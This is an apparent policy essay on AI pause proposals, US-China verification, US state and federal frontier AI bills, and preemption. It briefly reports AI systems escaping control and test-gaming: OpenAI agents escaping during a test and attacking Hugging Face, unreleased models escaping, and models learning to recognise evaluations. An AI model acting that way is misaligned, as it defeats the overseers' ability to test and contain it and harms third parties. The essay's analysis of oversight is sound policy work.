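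The second change would close a gap in the bill, which defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company and so doesn't count internal use. The bill does cover developers "taking steps to initiate a training run", which might let the department ask questions early, but only if it knew whom to ask. A company could also argue that the law covers only systems already trained with more than 10^26 operations.

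That threshold now looks like the bill's biggest weakness. It would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026, and the Energy Secretary could change it only if Congress passed a joint resolution. MIRI's assessment came out a year before Anthropic disclosed how little compute those models had used.

| Task in enforcing a pause | What the bill would provide | What would still be missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
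| Find computing clusters | Proposals for monitoring AI hardware and cloud computing | Power to carry them out |
| Learn what companies are training | Code, data and weights on request | Automatic notice before training or internal use |
| Judge capability | A government testing programme | Coverage of capable models below the threshold |
| Hear from insiders | Nothing specific | Protection for whistleblowers |
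| Order a stop | A ban on release by developers that won't take part | Power to stop training or to act on test results |
| Check that it happened | Nothing specific | Inspections or monitoring |

The hardware proposals come closest to what a pause would need most. They would be part of the Secretary's recommendation, and Congress would have to pass another law to act on them.

### Anthropic's case for an option to pause

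Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (June 2026), argues that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Their main reason for urgency is that AI is speeding up its own development. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Favaro and Clark think AI could start designing its own successors before most institutions are ready. They don't think the world has time to spend decades building trust and ways to verify compliance, as it did for earlier arms control such as the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

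Favaro and Clark say a meaningful pause needs several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each must be able to verify that the others have stopped. An agreement must also specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who judges disputes. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. One lab could stop immediately on its own, but Favaro and Clark think this would mainly change which company was ahead.

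According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself asks rivals to slow down*, Gary Marcus thinks Anthropic wants people to discuss a pause it doesn't plan to make, as publicity before its stock market listing. His suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic doesn't have to act on its promise until somebody builds a way to verify a pause. But the argument for developing verification doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. If verification takes five years to develop and the danger might arrive in three, governments that wait for proof of danger will be too late. Anthropic could show that it was serious by opening its own data centres to trials of verification equipment. Baker and colleagues list voluntary commitments by companies as one way to start such pilot programmes.

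On 6 December Amodei said that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that includes China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026). The option to pause may therefore never be used, but it could still be worth having if its burdens were small compared with the harm it might prevent.

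Scher and colleagues reject the idea of pausing later. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that once such a model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones. They add that more chips will have spread by then. But they accept that the political will for a full halt doesn't exist, so they propose reaching their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. MIRI and Anthropic disagree about when to stop, but both have reason to start building verification now.

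### What the United States and China would have to verify

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Each government would want to check compliance itself.

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors must confirm that the computing a country declares follows the rules and that the country has no undeclared large-scale computing.

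Inspectors could check declared computing by comparing the work an operator reports with what the data centre's chips could have done. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each as fast as in the earlier example. In 30 busy days they could do about 10^25 operations. If the operator's declared work adds up to 7 × 10^24, then 3 × 10^24 operations are unaccounted for, three times the limit on a single training run in MIRI's draft. Power meters could show whether the chips were idle. Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared run on secure computers to see whether the results match, though Baker and colleagues warn that a cheat might design code and data to fool this check.

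None of this would reveal an undeclared data centre, so states would depend on spies, whistleblowers, staff interviews and records of chip sales to find one. Baker and colleagues think the human sources could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. They think states could probably get around the technical checks until engineers made substantial progress on them, but they see a plausible way to solve every problem they identified.

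States would also need someone to judge disputes. MIRI's draft gives a country accused of cheating five days to explain itself. If that doesn't settle the dispute, it can go to an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. If one accuses the other, the accused will sit on the council that judges it. The draft's last resort is force, including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. That may deter violations, but it also makes a mistaken accusation very dangerous.

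The US and China have started with much smaller steps. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which looked likely to end a two-year freeze, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that they agreed on a channel for AI safety in September. Before their November meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also cover methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

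Testing and incident reporting are also the core of the moderate domestic agenda. They could help each side believe the other's warnings, but they don't limit what a country may train or reveal what it is hiding.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend that the two countries exchange technical best practices instead of seeking an arms-control-style deal, and that they keep export controls out of the talks. This would probably make the talks easier to sustain, but it would also make them less likely to lead to a verified pause, because negotiators could hardly discuss tracking chips without discussing chip exports.

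Verification might appeal even to people who oppose a pause. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how foreign buyers used American chips, it could replace some country-wide export bans with narrower rules, and American companies could sell more.

### When the measures could conflict

Rules that apply only when a model is released leave out the models that a pause most needs to cover. They may also encourage a company to keep its strongest model unreleased, where it can still speed up research or escape. But this is a drafting flaw in some of these laws, and both the SAFE AI Act and Amodei's outline avoid it. Even a law that covers only releases gives an enforcer more information than no law, unless officials assume that a company has no other models.

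A harder problem is that people may treat passing a test as permission to continue. Deadlines can make this worse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed framework in which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation must evaluate models before release but can't block them. If the center misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. If the center is short of staff, more models could be released before it finishes evaluating them.

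Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 60% of the dangerous ones and never fails a safe one. Out of 100 models, 88 pass, and 8 of those are dangerous. A model that passes therefore has about a 9% chance of being dangerous, down from 20%. That is useful information, but a 9% chance of a crash would be unacceptable for a passenger plane. If newer models learn to recognise the test and it catches only 10% of the dangerous ones, the risk after a pass is still about 18%.

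Scher and colleagues would go further because they think nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI. If they are right, no regulator has good grounds for approving superintelligence. But companies in most places can already release models without passing a test, so a test does harm only if it replaces another source of caution, such as fear of lawsuits. Legislators could reduce that risk by stating that passing is no defence in court, and by delaying a model's release if its evaluators run out of time.

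The broadest objection is about safety work itself. In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, separates problems that company leaders and policymakers can easily see from those they can't. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI while they can see a serious unsolved problem. Solving the visible problems therefore brings deployment forward, even though hidden ones may remain. Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems may do little to reduce existential risk, or may even increase it.

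Events in 2026 only partly support Dai's argument. Anthropic's pause on general releases fits it, because better filters against misuse will end the pause whether or not the models have deeper faults. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite rating it "critical" for cyber risk. If a company is willing to release a model with a known danger, fixing that danger makes people safer without bringing the release forward much.

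Dai's argument also applies much more to some moderate measures than to others. A rule that makes companies block requests for help with bioweapons removes a visible problem, whereas incident reports, whistleblower protections and good evaluations can make hidden problems visible, which, if Dai is right, gives leaders more reason to hold back.

Campaigners for a conditional pause can't object to all safety work that makes development acceptable, because their own proposals rely on it. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems and agree on which methods work. Moderate safety work would conflict with that aim if it persuaded governments to resume development before the evidence was good enough.

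## Does passing a modest law make a stricter one more likely?

When Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, said legislators had shown that California's SB 53 was "merely a first step" (City & State New York, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, 2025). Many supporters of modest AI laws also hope that stricter ones will follow, while many opponents fear that reporting rules will lead to audits, then licences, then a ban. The two camps disagree about whether a strict law would be good, but "stepping stone" and "slippery slope" both mean that passing a modest law makes a stricter one more likely.

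Both camps believe that a stricter law is more likely if a modest one passes than if it doesn't. People who think a weak law uses up the will to act believe it is less likely. The order in which the laws pass can't show who is right. Suppose an alarming cyberattack raises the chance of a strict law from 10% to 40%, whether or not a modest law already exists. If there is a modest law and the strict one then passes, the modest law will seem to have helped, even though it made no difference.

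### How one law can lead to another

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) uses "slippery slope" for any case where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will bring about one you oppose. If you want the second decision, the first is a stepping stone. Volokh argues that a clear line between the two decisions, which people often cite to dismiss such arguments, matters only if other voters and legislators will choose to stop there.

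A modest law can make a stricter one more likely by lowering the cost of the stricter one. Volokh imagines a town deciding whether to put police cameras on its streets. Of its voters, 20% want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. But 30% of each of the last two groups think the equipment costs too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition gets 42% of the vote and fails. A proposal for plain cameras gets 56% and passes. Once the town has paid for the cameras, the cost objection disappears, and 60% will vote to add face recognition. The voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the result they liked least, though nobody changed their mind about surveillance.

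An AI testing office could have the same effect as the cameras. Setting one up means hiring scarce specialists, agreeing on methods and getting access to models. Once the office exists, letting it block models that fail its tests adds little expense. A legislator who thought a licensing agency too expensive might therefore support giving the office that power a few years later.

People may also want a stricter law because the first one isn't working. Volokh's example is someone who would prefer marijuana to be legal, but who would rather see a ban strictly enforced than widely ignored. In May 2026 Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored New York's AI law RAISE in the state Senate, introduced a further bill, whose text and supporting memo appear in Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*. According to the memo, RAISE was "a meaningful first step" but left a gap, because nobody checks whether companies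 follow the safety frameworks it makes them write. The new bill would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year, accredited by the state office that RAISE created. So RAISE supplied both a reason for the new bill and an office to help carry it out. The bill is still in committee.

Laws can change attitudes too. Most voters have no time to study AI, so they may take the existence of a safety law as a sign that experts found a real danger. Volokh expects this effect to be stronger when a subject is complicated and people have no firm views on it, and weaker when they see the law as a deal for special interests. AI is complicated, but City & State New York reported that California's legislators significantly changed SB 53 at the urging of wealthy AI developers, and that kind of history makes people less inclined to defer to a law.

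The effect on attitudes also depends on which principle people take from the law. SB 53 helps a stricter bill if people conclude from it that AI might cause a catastrophe and that the state has to prevent it, but not if they conclude that a published safety plan is enough.

A new law can create groups that want it strengthened. Audit requirements, for instance, create a market for auditors, who would gain from more frequent and more demanding audits. Auditors would be less reliable allies for a ban, because they would lose their clients unless governments hired them to enforce it. Moderate rules also let AI companies keep growing, so campaigners for a pause have some reason to worry that the industry will be a stronger opponent in several years. Volokh makes a similar point about marijuana, arguing that if legislators allowed sales but not advertising, they would soon face a rich, legal industry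 lobbying to advertise.

Small steps may also pass because few people bother to fight them. Voters save their attention for big changes, and legislators don't want to look extreme by opposing minor ones. A state might move this way from requiring published frameworks to requiring yearly audits, and then more frequent ones. A country is much less likely to reach a ban on superintelligence this way, because a ban is clearly a major change.

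Finally, a victory gives legislators evidence of a movement's strength. They rarely know how much a vote will hurt them politically, so they look at which movements have been winning. Volokh notes that gun-control supporters celebrated the House's passage of the Brady Bill in 1991 partly because it showed that the National Rifle Association could lose.

He also accepts that a modest law can make a stricter one less likely if it passes and more likely if it is blocked. If opponents defeat a modest gun law, an angry public may demand a total ban. An AI company that fears a ban could support audits to make one less likely.

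### How a weak law can use up the will to act

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, has argued that weak AI rules may be as harmful as none. In June, three of its leaders warned against a federal law that would require basic disclosures and stop states from asking for more (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025, *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*). They think such a law would "legitimize the AI industry's behavior" while business carried on as usual. They support disclosure across the whole AI supply chain, but they also want testing before deployment, limits on the use of personal data, and bans on the worst kinds of AI.

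Brennan and colleagues cite facial recognition as a precedent. In 2019, as calls grew for a ban on its use in policing and other sensitive areas, several technology companies stopped resisting regulation and began saying they supported it. Washington State eventually passed a law with Microsoft's backing. According to Brennan and colleagues, the law provided for optional audits and consultation, whereas many advocates had wanted to ban police use.

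The Washington case shows how a company can offer a mild law as an alternative to a strict one. It's weaker evidence that the mild law prevented a ban, because nobody knows whether a statewide ban would otherwise have passed. The law also didn't end the campaign. In 2021, King County, which includes Seattle, banned its own agencies from using facial recognition.

A more specific version of the worry came up while California was debating SB 53. A 2025 draft would have required yearly independent audits, but only from 2030. A legislative committee chose that date to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. One contributor to an online forum objected that by 2030 AI might have killed everyone, or changed politics so much that the rule no longer mattered. The contributor feared that once legislators had passed this requirement, they would not bother to pass one that took effect sooner.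 Someone replied that other states or Congress could still act sooner, and that a Californian law gave them no obvious reason not to.

California's legislators dropped the audit clause before passing the bill, so the objection was never properly tested. In July 2026 Illinois required audits starting in 2028, which fits the reply better. But a distant deadline could still make earlier audits harder to pass in the state that sets it. If California had kept the clause, a legislator proposing audits for 2027 would have had to explain why the state should abandon a compromise it had just made.

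The substitution argument also works only if a better law was available. The law professor Peter Salib doubted this in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (2025). He was writing about people who fear AI catastrophes but opposed RAISE and SB 1047 as badly drafted and preferred to wait for Congress. Salib thought the likely alternatives were a worse law or no law, and he predicted no federal action on AI safety any time soon. Eighteen months later, Congress has still passed no AI safety law, although it is considering much stronger bills than he expected.

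### From SB 1047 to the federal bills

The American record starts with an ambitious bill that failed. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, as the first state or federal bill to focus on extreme risks from frontier AI. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully, exposed them to new liability if a model caused or materially enabled critical harm, and required cloud companies to monitor customers who were developing AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

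| Bill | What happened | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed, September 2024 | New liability, shutdown ability, monitoring of cloud customers |
| RAISE, New York, first version | Legislature passed it, June 2025 | Ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk; fines up to $30 million |
| SB 53, California | Signed, September 2025 | Disclosure and incident reports; fines up to $1 million |
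| RAISE, rewritten | Agreed December 2025, final in March 2026 | No deployment ban; faster reports and a new state office; fines up to $3 million |
| SB 315, Illinois | Signed, July 2026 | Adds yearly outside audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI, Congress | Not law in early December 2026 | Power to block dangerous models |

The bills became weaker before they became stronger. Phillips-Robins and Singer attribute the turn towards transparency in 2025 partly to the fight over SB 1047. New York's legislators were less cautious. In June 2025 they passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), which prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

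SB 53 then became law, and Hochul used it against the New York bill. City & State New York reported that she opened negotiations by proposing a near copy of the California law and treated it as her best offer. The New York bill lost its deployment ban and a threshold based on computing spending, which would have covered well-funded companies with little revenue. Its maximum fines fell by 90%.

This is the best evidence from AI legislation for the substitution argument. Governor Hochul wanted a weaker bill than RAISE, and California had just enacted one, SB 53, that she could offer instead. But without a milder text to offer, she might have vetoed RAISE altogether, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 may have led New York to drop RAISE's deployment ban, but it may also have prevented a veto of the whole bill.

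The legislators did win some provisions, including the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and the new state office. Companies must also report any incident they reasonably believe has occurred, and their safety plans must describe in "detail" how they "handle" risks, a word that replaced "approach" in Hochul's version. Bores was referring to these gains when he said SB 53 was not the ceiling.

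The concessions mattered within months. Under the June 2025 text, a frontier model acting autonomously without a user's request was a reportable incident if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. That would probably have covered OpenAI's escaped agents, which attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, if the models were expensive enough. The text defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, plus some costly models derived from them. The deployment ban would not have helped, because it exempted evaluation and the agents escaped during a test.

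Audits have a different history, because legislators had removed them from RAISE before Hochul became involved. The first New York State Senate version, from March 2025, referred to an audit report and had a section protecting employees, but the bill that passed in June had neither. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says New York passed an audit requirement and later stripped it out, but the text that passed contained none. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's expert group had also recommended outside audits. MultiState predicted that safety advocates would try to add audits to the existing laws.

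The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously and the Senate passed it almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, but three technology trade groups argued that audits were premature without certified auditors or settled safety standards.

The earlier laws probably made it easier for those two companies to agree. Both already had to write a safety framework for California, so the Illinois law would only add an outside check of a document they would have produced anyway. This is Volokh's cost mechanism, applied to the companies instead of the government. It explains a move from disclosure to audits much better than a move from audits to a pause, because a company's existing paperwork would save it almost nothing under a pause.

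### Amodei's account of why transparency came first

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives a stepping-stone argument from inside the industry. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but didn't know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law written then might have imposed pointless work and missed the largest risks. He had learned this from Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. He thinks a company following a fixed list of requirements can easily end up devoting 95% of its compliance effort to things that turn out to matter very little, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list.

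Anthropic supported transparency first because it expected disclosure and incident reports to show the public what was going wrong, and legislators could then write narrower, better laws. Amodei lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as results of this approach. He concedes that such measures are "not enough", but says they had felt like all that was possible.

By June he thought transparency alone was no longer enough. He wanted qualified outsiders to test powerful models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He thought the government should be able to block a model that failed, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft. He added that the most powerful systems might one day resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft and need even stricter rules, and that legislators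 should lay the foundations for those rules now.

Newsom's veto supports the claim that little more was possible in California. But New York's legislature voted for a deployment ban in June 2025, and the obstacle there was a governor under industry pressure rather than a general inability to imagine the risk. Amodei also says he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, so Anthropic's hesitation was part of the political situation he describes.

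His theory predicts that evidence from transparency laws will lead to the next round of laws, but so far they have supplied little. Amodei treats Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, as a turning point, but his own company announced it in April 2026. SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face attack and played no part in bringing it to light. Leading companies were also publishing safety policies and test results before any state required them to, so even useful disclosures in 2026 are hard to credit to the laws. California's first summaries of incident reports, due in January 2027, will be a better test.

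### Earlier laws or the shocks of 2026?

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate to the Mythos announcement. He saw it most clearly in the Trump administration, whose officials had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to override state safety laws. Mythos's ability to break into important software is a much more plausible cause of their change than SB 53, a law they wanted to abolish.

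The timing of the federal bills also suggests that Mythos influenced them. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after releasing a discussion draft, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The draft therefore dates from early June, two months after Mythos and more than a month before anyone outside OpenAI knew what its agents had done. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July, the same day Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The attack may have sped up these bills, but their sponsors had probably settled most of the contents already. The attack more clearly influenced later proposals, including the ban Sanders announced in September and Amodei's plan for pacing.

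Before Mythos, between Newsom's veto in September 2024 and the RAISE deal in December 2025, supporters of stronger rules lost the liability in SB 1047, the deployment ban in RAISE, and audits in both states. In the eight months after Mythos, Illinois enacted audits and members of Congress proposed blocking power three times. Audits and deployment bans were old proposals that revived when the danger became easier to see, not new ideas that legislators reached through SB 53.

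The earlier laws still gave Illinois tested definitions to copy and gave companies experience complying. State laws also gave the industry a reason to want a single federal law. The discussion draft behind FRONTIER would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In the memo for his New York audit bill, Gounardes points to the gap that RAISE left and adds that the case for outside checks "makes itself" now that companies have disclosed models that can find major security flaws on their own.

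The earlier laws seem to have done more than the shocks of 2026 to shape the wording of the new proposals, while the shocks seem to have done more to make legislators willing to consider them. No American legislature has passed a pause or a ban, so this record contains no case of a modest law leading to one. Legislators have moved from disclosure to audits, and from audits to proposals for blocking power.

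When politicians and campaigners call a bill a first step, they don't commit anyone to a second, so the label is also an unreliable sign that a stricter law will follow. Bores described SB 53 as a first step, Gounardes said the same of RAISE, and a supporter quoted in the FRONTIER Act's press release, published by Capitol Releases, called that bill "a very promising first step".

### Evidence from climate policy

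Climate policy has a longer record, and researchers have studied both sides of the question there.

Six experiments published in 2019 tested something close to the substitution argument. Behavioural scientists asked people to imagine they were policymakers deciding whether to introduce a carbon tax, in most versions $40 a ton. Some could choose only the tax or nothing. Others could also choose a "nudge", a mild rule that would put households on a green energy plan unless they opted out. They could choose both.

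In the first experiment, which had 201 participants, 70% supported the tax when it was the only option and 55% did when the nudge was available too. A repeat with about 400 people found a smaller drop, from 72% to 63%, which could have been chance (p = 0.07). In another experiment, support fell from 45% to 26% when the researchers added the green energy nudge, but only to 44% when they added a nudge about retirement saving. So people seem to have treated the mild climate measure as a substitute for the costly one, rather than just being reluctant to choose two policies at once.

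People with policy training responded the same way. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, 76% supported the tax when asked about it first, but only 59% did when asked about the nudge first. Asking about the tax first didn't reduce support for the nudge.

In the last experiment, explaining how little the nudge would do increased support for the tax. Among participants who considered the nudge first, 60% supported the tax without the explanation and 72% with it. Support for the nudge hardly changed.

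A transparency law, like the nudge, is cheap and popular, while a pause, like the tax, imposes visible costs. If the experiment's result carries over to AI regulation, sponsors who oversell a modest law weaken the case for stricter rules. When Hochul agreed to sign RAISE, Gounardes called it "the strongest law in the country." Five months later, he was telling legislators about the gap it had left, which is closer to the wording that worked in the experiment.

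But the experiments lasted minutes and the choices were hypothetical, so participants never lived under the nudge long enough to see emissions keep rising. Most of Volokh's mechanisms take time, because agencies have to gain experience, new constituencies have to organise and voters have to see breaches. Although the experiments are therefore good evidence of how people react when offered an easy option, they are poor evidence of what a legislature does years after taking one.

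*Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) proposes that governments start from the policy they eventually need, identify the barriers to it, and choose early measures that remove them. One barrier is the fear that other places will free-ride on a costly policy, according to *What stands in the way becomes the way* (Legal Planet, 2018), a summary by one of the paper's co-authors. Another barrier is cost. A subsidy that makes solar panels cheaper, for example, also makes a later carbon tax less painful, because people have something affordable to switch to.

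Pahle and colleagues illustrate policy sequencing with Germany and California, both leaders in climate policy. Two successes chosen as illustrations can show that sequencing is possible, but not how often it works. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world’s largest emitters*, studied the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters and found a consistent pattern of policy sequences leading towards carbon pricing. This makes it harder to argue that early, weaker measures usually block later ones. It doesn't show that the early measures caused the later ones, since a country that was becoming more worried about the climate would probably pass the easy measures first anyway.

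AI measures described as "moderate" differ in how far they remove barriers to a pause, so some are better first steps than others. A public register of large computing clusters or trials of verification equipment would remove a barrier. A duty to publish a safety framework would do very little to remove one, although it may help with audits.

Timing is the biggest reason for caution about the comparison with climate policy. Climate sequences can run for decades. When Germany was planning its exit from coal, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Overcoming barriers for climate policy* recommended closing some plants in the next few years and linking this to higher carbon prices in the following decade. Amodei wrote in June that AI policy was already at least a year behind the technology. Even a sound sequence can reach its second step too late, so the dates in a modest AI law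 may matter as much as its contents. Gounardes's audit bill at least sets a date for its stricter step. Companies could at first choose any verifier, provided neither had a financial stake in the other, but from 2029 they could use only state-accredited ones.

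## When does a compromise law prevent stronger rules?

Gounardes can tighten New York's audit rules only while New York has the power to write them. Congress could take that power away through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Supporters of preemption want companies to follow one set of rules. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) quotes President Trump's November 2025 demand for a single federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes".

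Without preemption, a modest federal law sets a minimum that states can exceed. With it, the same law can also become a maximum.

### One rule under three kinds of preemption

Suppose Congress required only that frontier developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. The table shows what would happen to five invented state laws under "narrow" and "broad" preemption. Narrow preemption overrides state laws only on the subjects the federal law covers, which here are frameworks and incident reports. Broad preemption overrides any state law aimed at AI development.

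| State law | No preemption | Narrow preemption | Broad preemption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Applies | Overridden | Overridden |
| Yearly outside audits | Applies | Applies | Overridden |
| A pause on training above a compute limit | Applies | Applies | Overridden |
| A ban on training chatbots to pose as children in sexual conversations | Applies | Applies | Overridden |
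| A general law against fraud | Applies | Applies | Applies |

Narrow preemption would give companies 12 extra days to report an incident. That is a real loss, but Congress could avoid it by copying the shorter deadline. Broad preemption would remove the audits without replacing them, because the federal law in this example requires none.

None of these versions would stop Congress from passing a pause or a ban later. But broad preemption would stop a state from trying one first, and a California law could affect much of the industry.

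### Updating, blocking and start dates

A modest law is most likely to prevent stronger rules if it overrides state law and is also hard to update. The standard can still rise if either the states or a federal agency can set stricter rules. If neither can, only Congress can strengthen the rules, and it hasn't yet passed an AI safety law.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes a similar argument against copying SB 53 into federal law. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* calls California's law a good first step for transparency, but says a company could comply while announcing that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant. A company could also drop a safety commitment by publishing a new framework. If it found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use, SB 53 wouldn't require it to reduce that risk.

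California can repair these gaps fairly easily, because its legislature is very active. Congress can take years to amend a law even when most people agree on the change. ARI therefore wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which developers, models and incidents the law covers, set minimum safety measures, and act quickly in an emergency. Critics such as Dean Ball would reply that a regulator with so much discretion may use it for purposes Congress never intended.

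The burden of proof matters when a law lets the government block a model. Under a licensing system, the developer has to show that its model is safe enough. If the regulator has to get a court order instead, it must show that the model is dangerous. Tests of frontier models are often inconclusive, so who bears the burden could decide many cases. If nobody can tell whether a model would evade its developer's control, a licensing agency keeps it off the market, while a court probably lets the developer release it.

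In its June 2026 policy blueprint, OpenAI called for mandatory federal evaluation of the most capable models but said the evaluating agency should not be able to "approve or block deployments", according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

A federal law can also leave a gap if it overrides state laws before its own rules take effect. Suppose it overrides them for three years from the day the president signs it, but gives the regulator 18 months to write the new rules. For half of the three years, neither state nor federal rules would apply. Congress could prevent this by starting preemption on the day the federal rules take effect.

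### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Obernolte had supported a 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI, and had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him. Trahan had favoured more oversight, and wrote that she decided to work on the bill because of Mythos's hacking ability. Bullock, a LawAI researcher, called the draft a true bipartisan compromise and said that everyone hates it.

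The draft's main attraction for safety advocates was its audit system. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would get $100 million a year and the power to license auditors, revoke licences and set minimum requirements for audits. Auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, whereas Illinois's auditors check only whether the company follows its own framework. Illinois also has no explicit power to write detailed audit rules. Companies there will choose and pay their auditors, and Bullock expects the auditors to compete by causing their clients as little trouble as possible.

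The Commerce Department could also set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. Bullock illustrates the need for this with Elon Musk's company xAI, which complies with SB 53 by describing its safety practices in brief and general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more.

The draft protected whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law, although dangerous work inside an AI company might be legal. It also left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate. Trahan's office signalled that it might fix both problems.

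In return for these federal rules, the draft would override for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still regulate how people use AI, and general laws would still apply to AI companies.

Some supporters said this would affect only frontier safety laws such as SB 53. Bullock thinks courts would read it more broadly. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have to compare it with other wordings. A law that overrides state rules "relating to" a subject covers any state law connected to that subject. The federal law on spam email uses "expressly regulates", which covers only state laws whose text openly regulates the subject. Bullock places the draft's wording between these two and expects courts to consider what a state law does in practice.

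He cites the Supreme Court case *National Meat Association v. Harris*. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, but California had banned the sale of meat from certain pigs. The court held that federal law overrode the sales ban because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses. Federal law might likewise override a state law on selling or operating chatbots if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models.

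On this reading, the clause would almost certainly override a Texas law against developing AI systems that pose as children while describing sexual conduct. It might also override several states' child-safety rules for chatbots. New York probably couldn't have revived its abandoned ban on deploying high-risk models, because the draft's definition of "development" includes deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy.

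Bullock worried more about laws that states hadn't passed yet. He expects that as AI becomes more dangerous, states will pass rules in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. The draft would have stopped states from passing them during those years, and Congress might not have acted instead.

### Why safety advocates disagreed

Transformer reported that ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, opposed the draft. Anton Leicht thought the trade was worthwhile because the government would start building the federal institutions needed to govern AI. He didn't think the country had time to wait for a Democratic Congress to pass something better.

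Much of this disagreement comes from different forecasts. People who expect states to keep passing stronger laws would expect to lose much more from a three-year freeze than people who think only the federal government can handle very dangerous AI. The second group would also expect to gain a regulator that had already hired staff and written rules when the danger arrived.

Bullock accepted much of Leicht's argument. He thinks AI could have extremely serious effects on national security within ten years, and possibly within two. The federal government would then have to do most of the regulating, since states have far fewer experts and can't run national security projects. An agency can't build that expertise in a few months, so he wants Congress to start now. Even if the current Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had little interest in enforcing a new law, a more worried government could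 use it later.

Bullock also pointed to what happens without such a law. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Bullock took no firm position on whether the danger justified this, but the government had used powers written for other purposes, and the company had no proper way to contest the decision.

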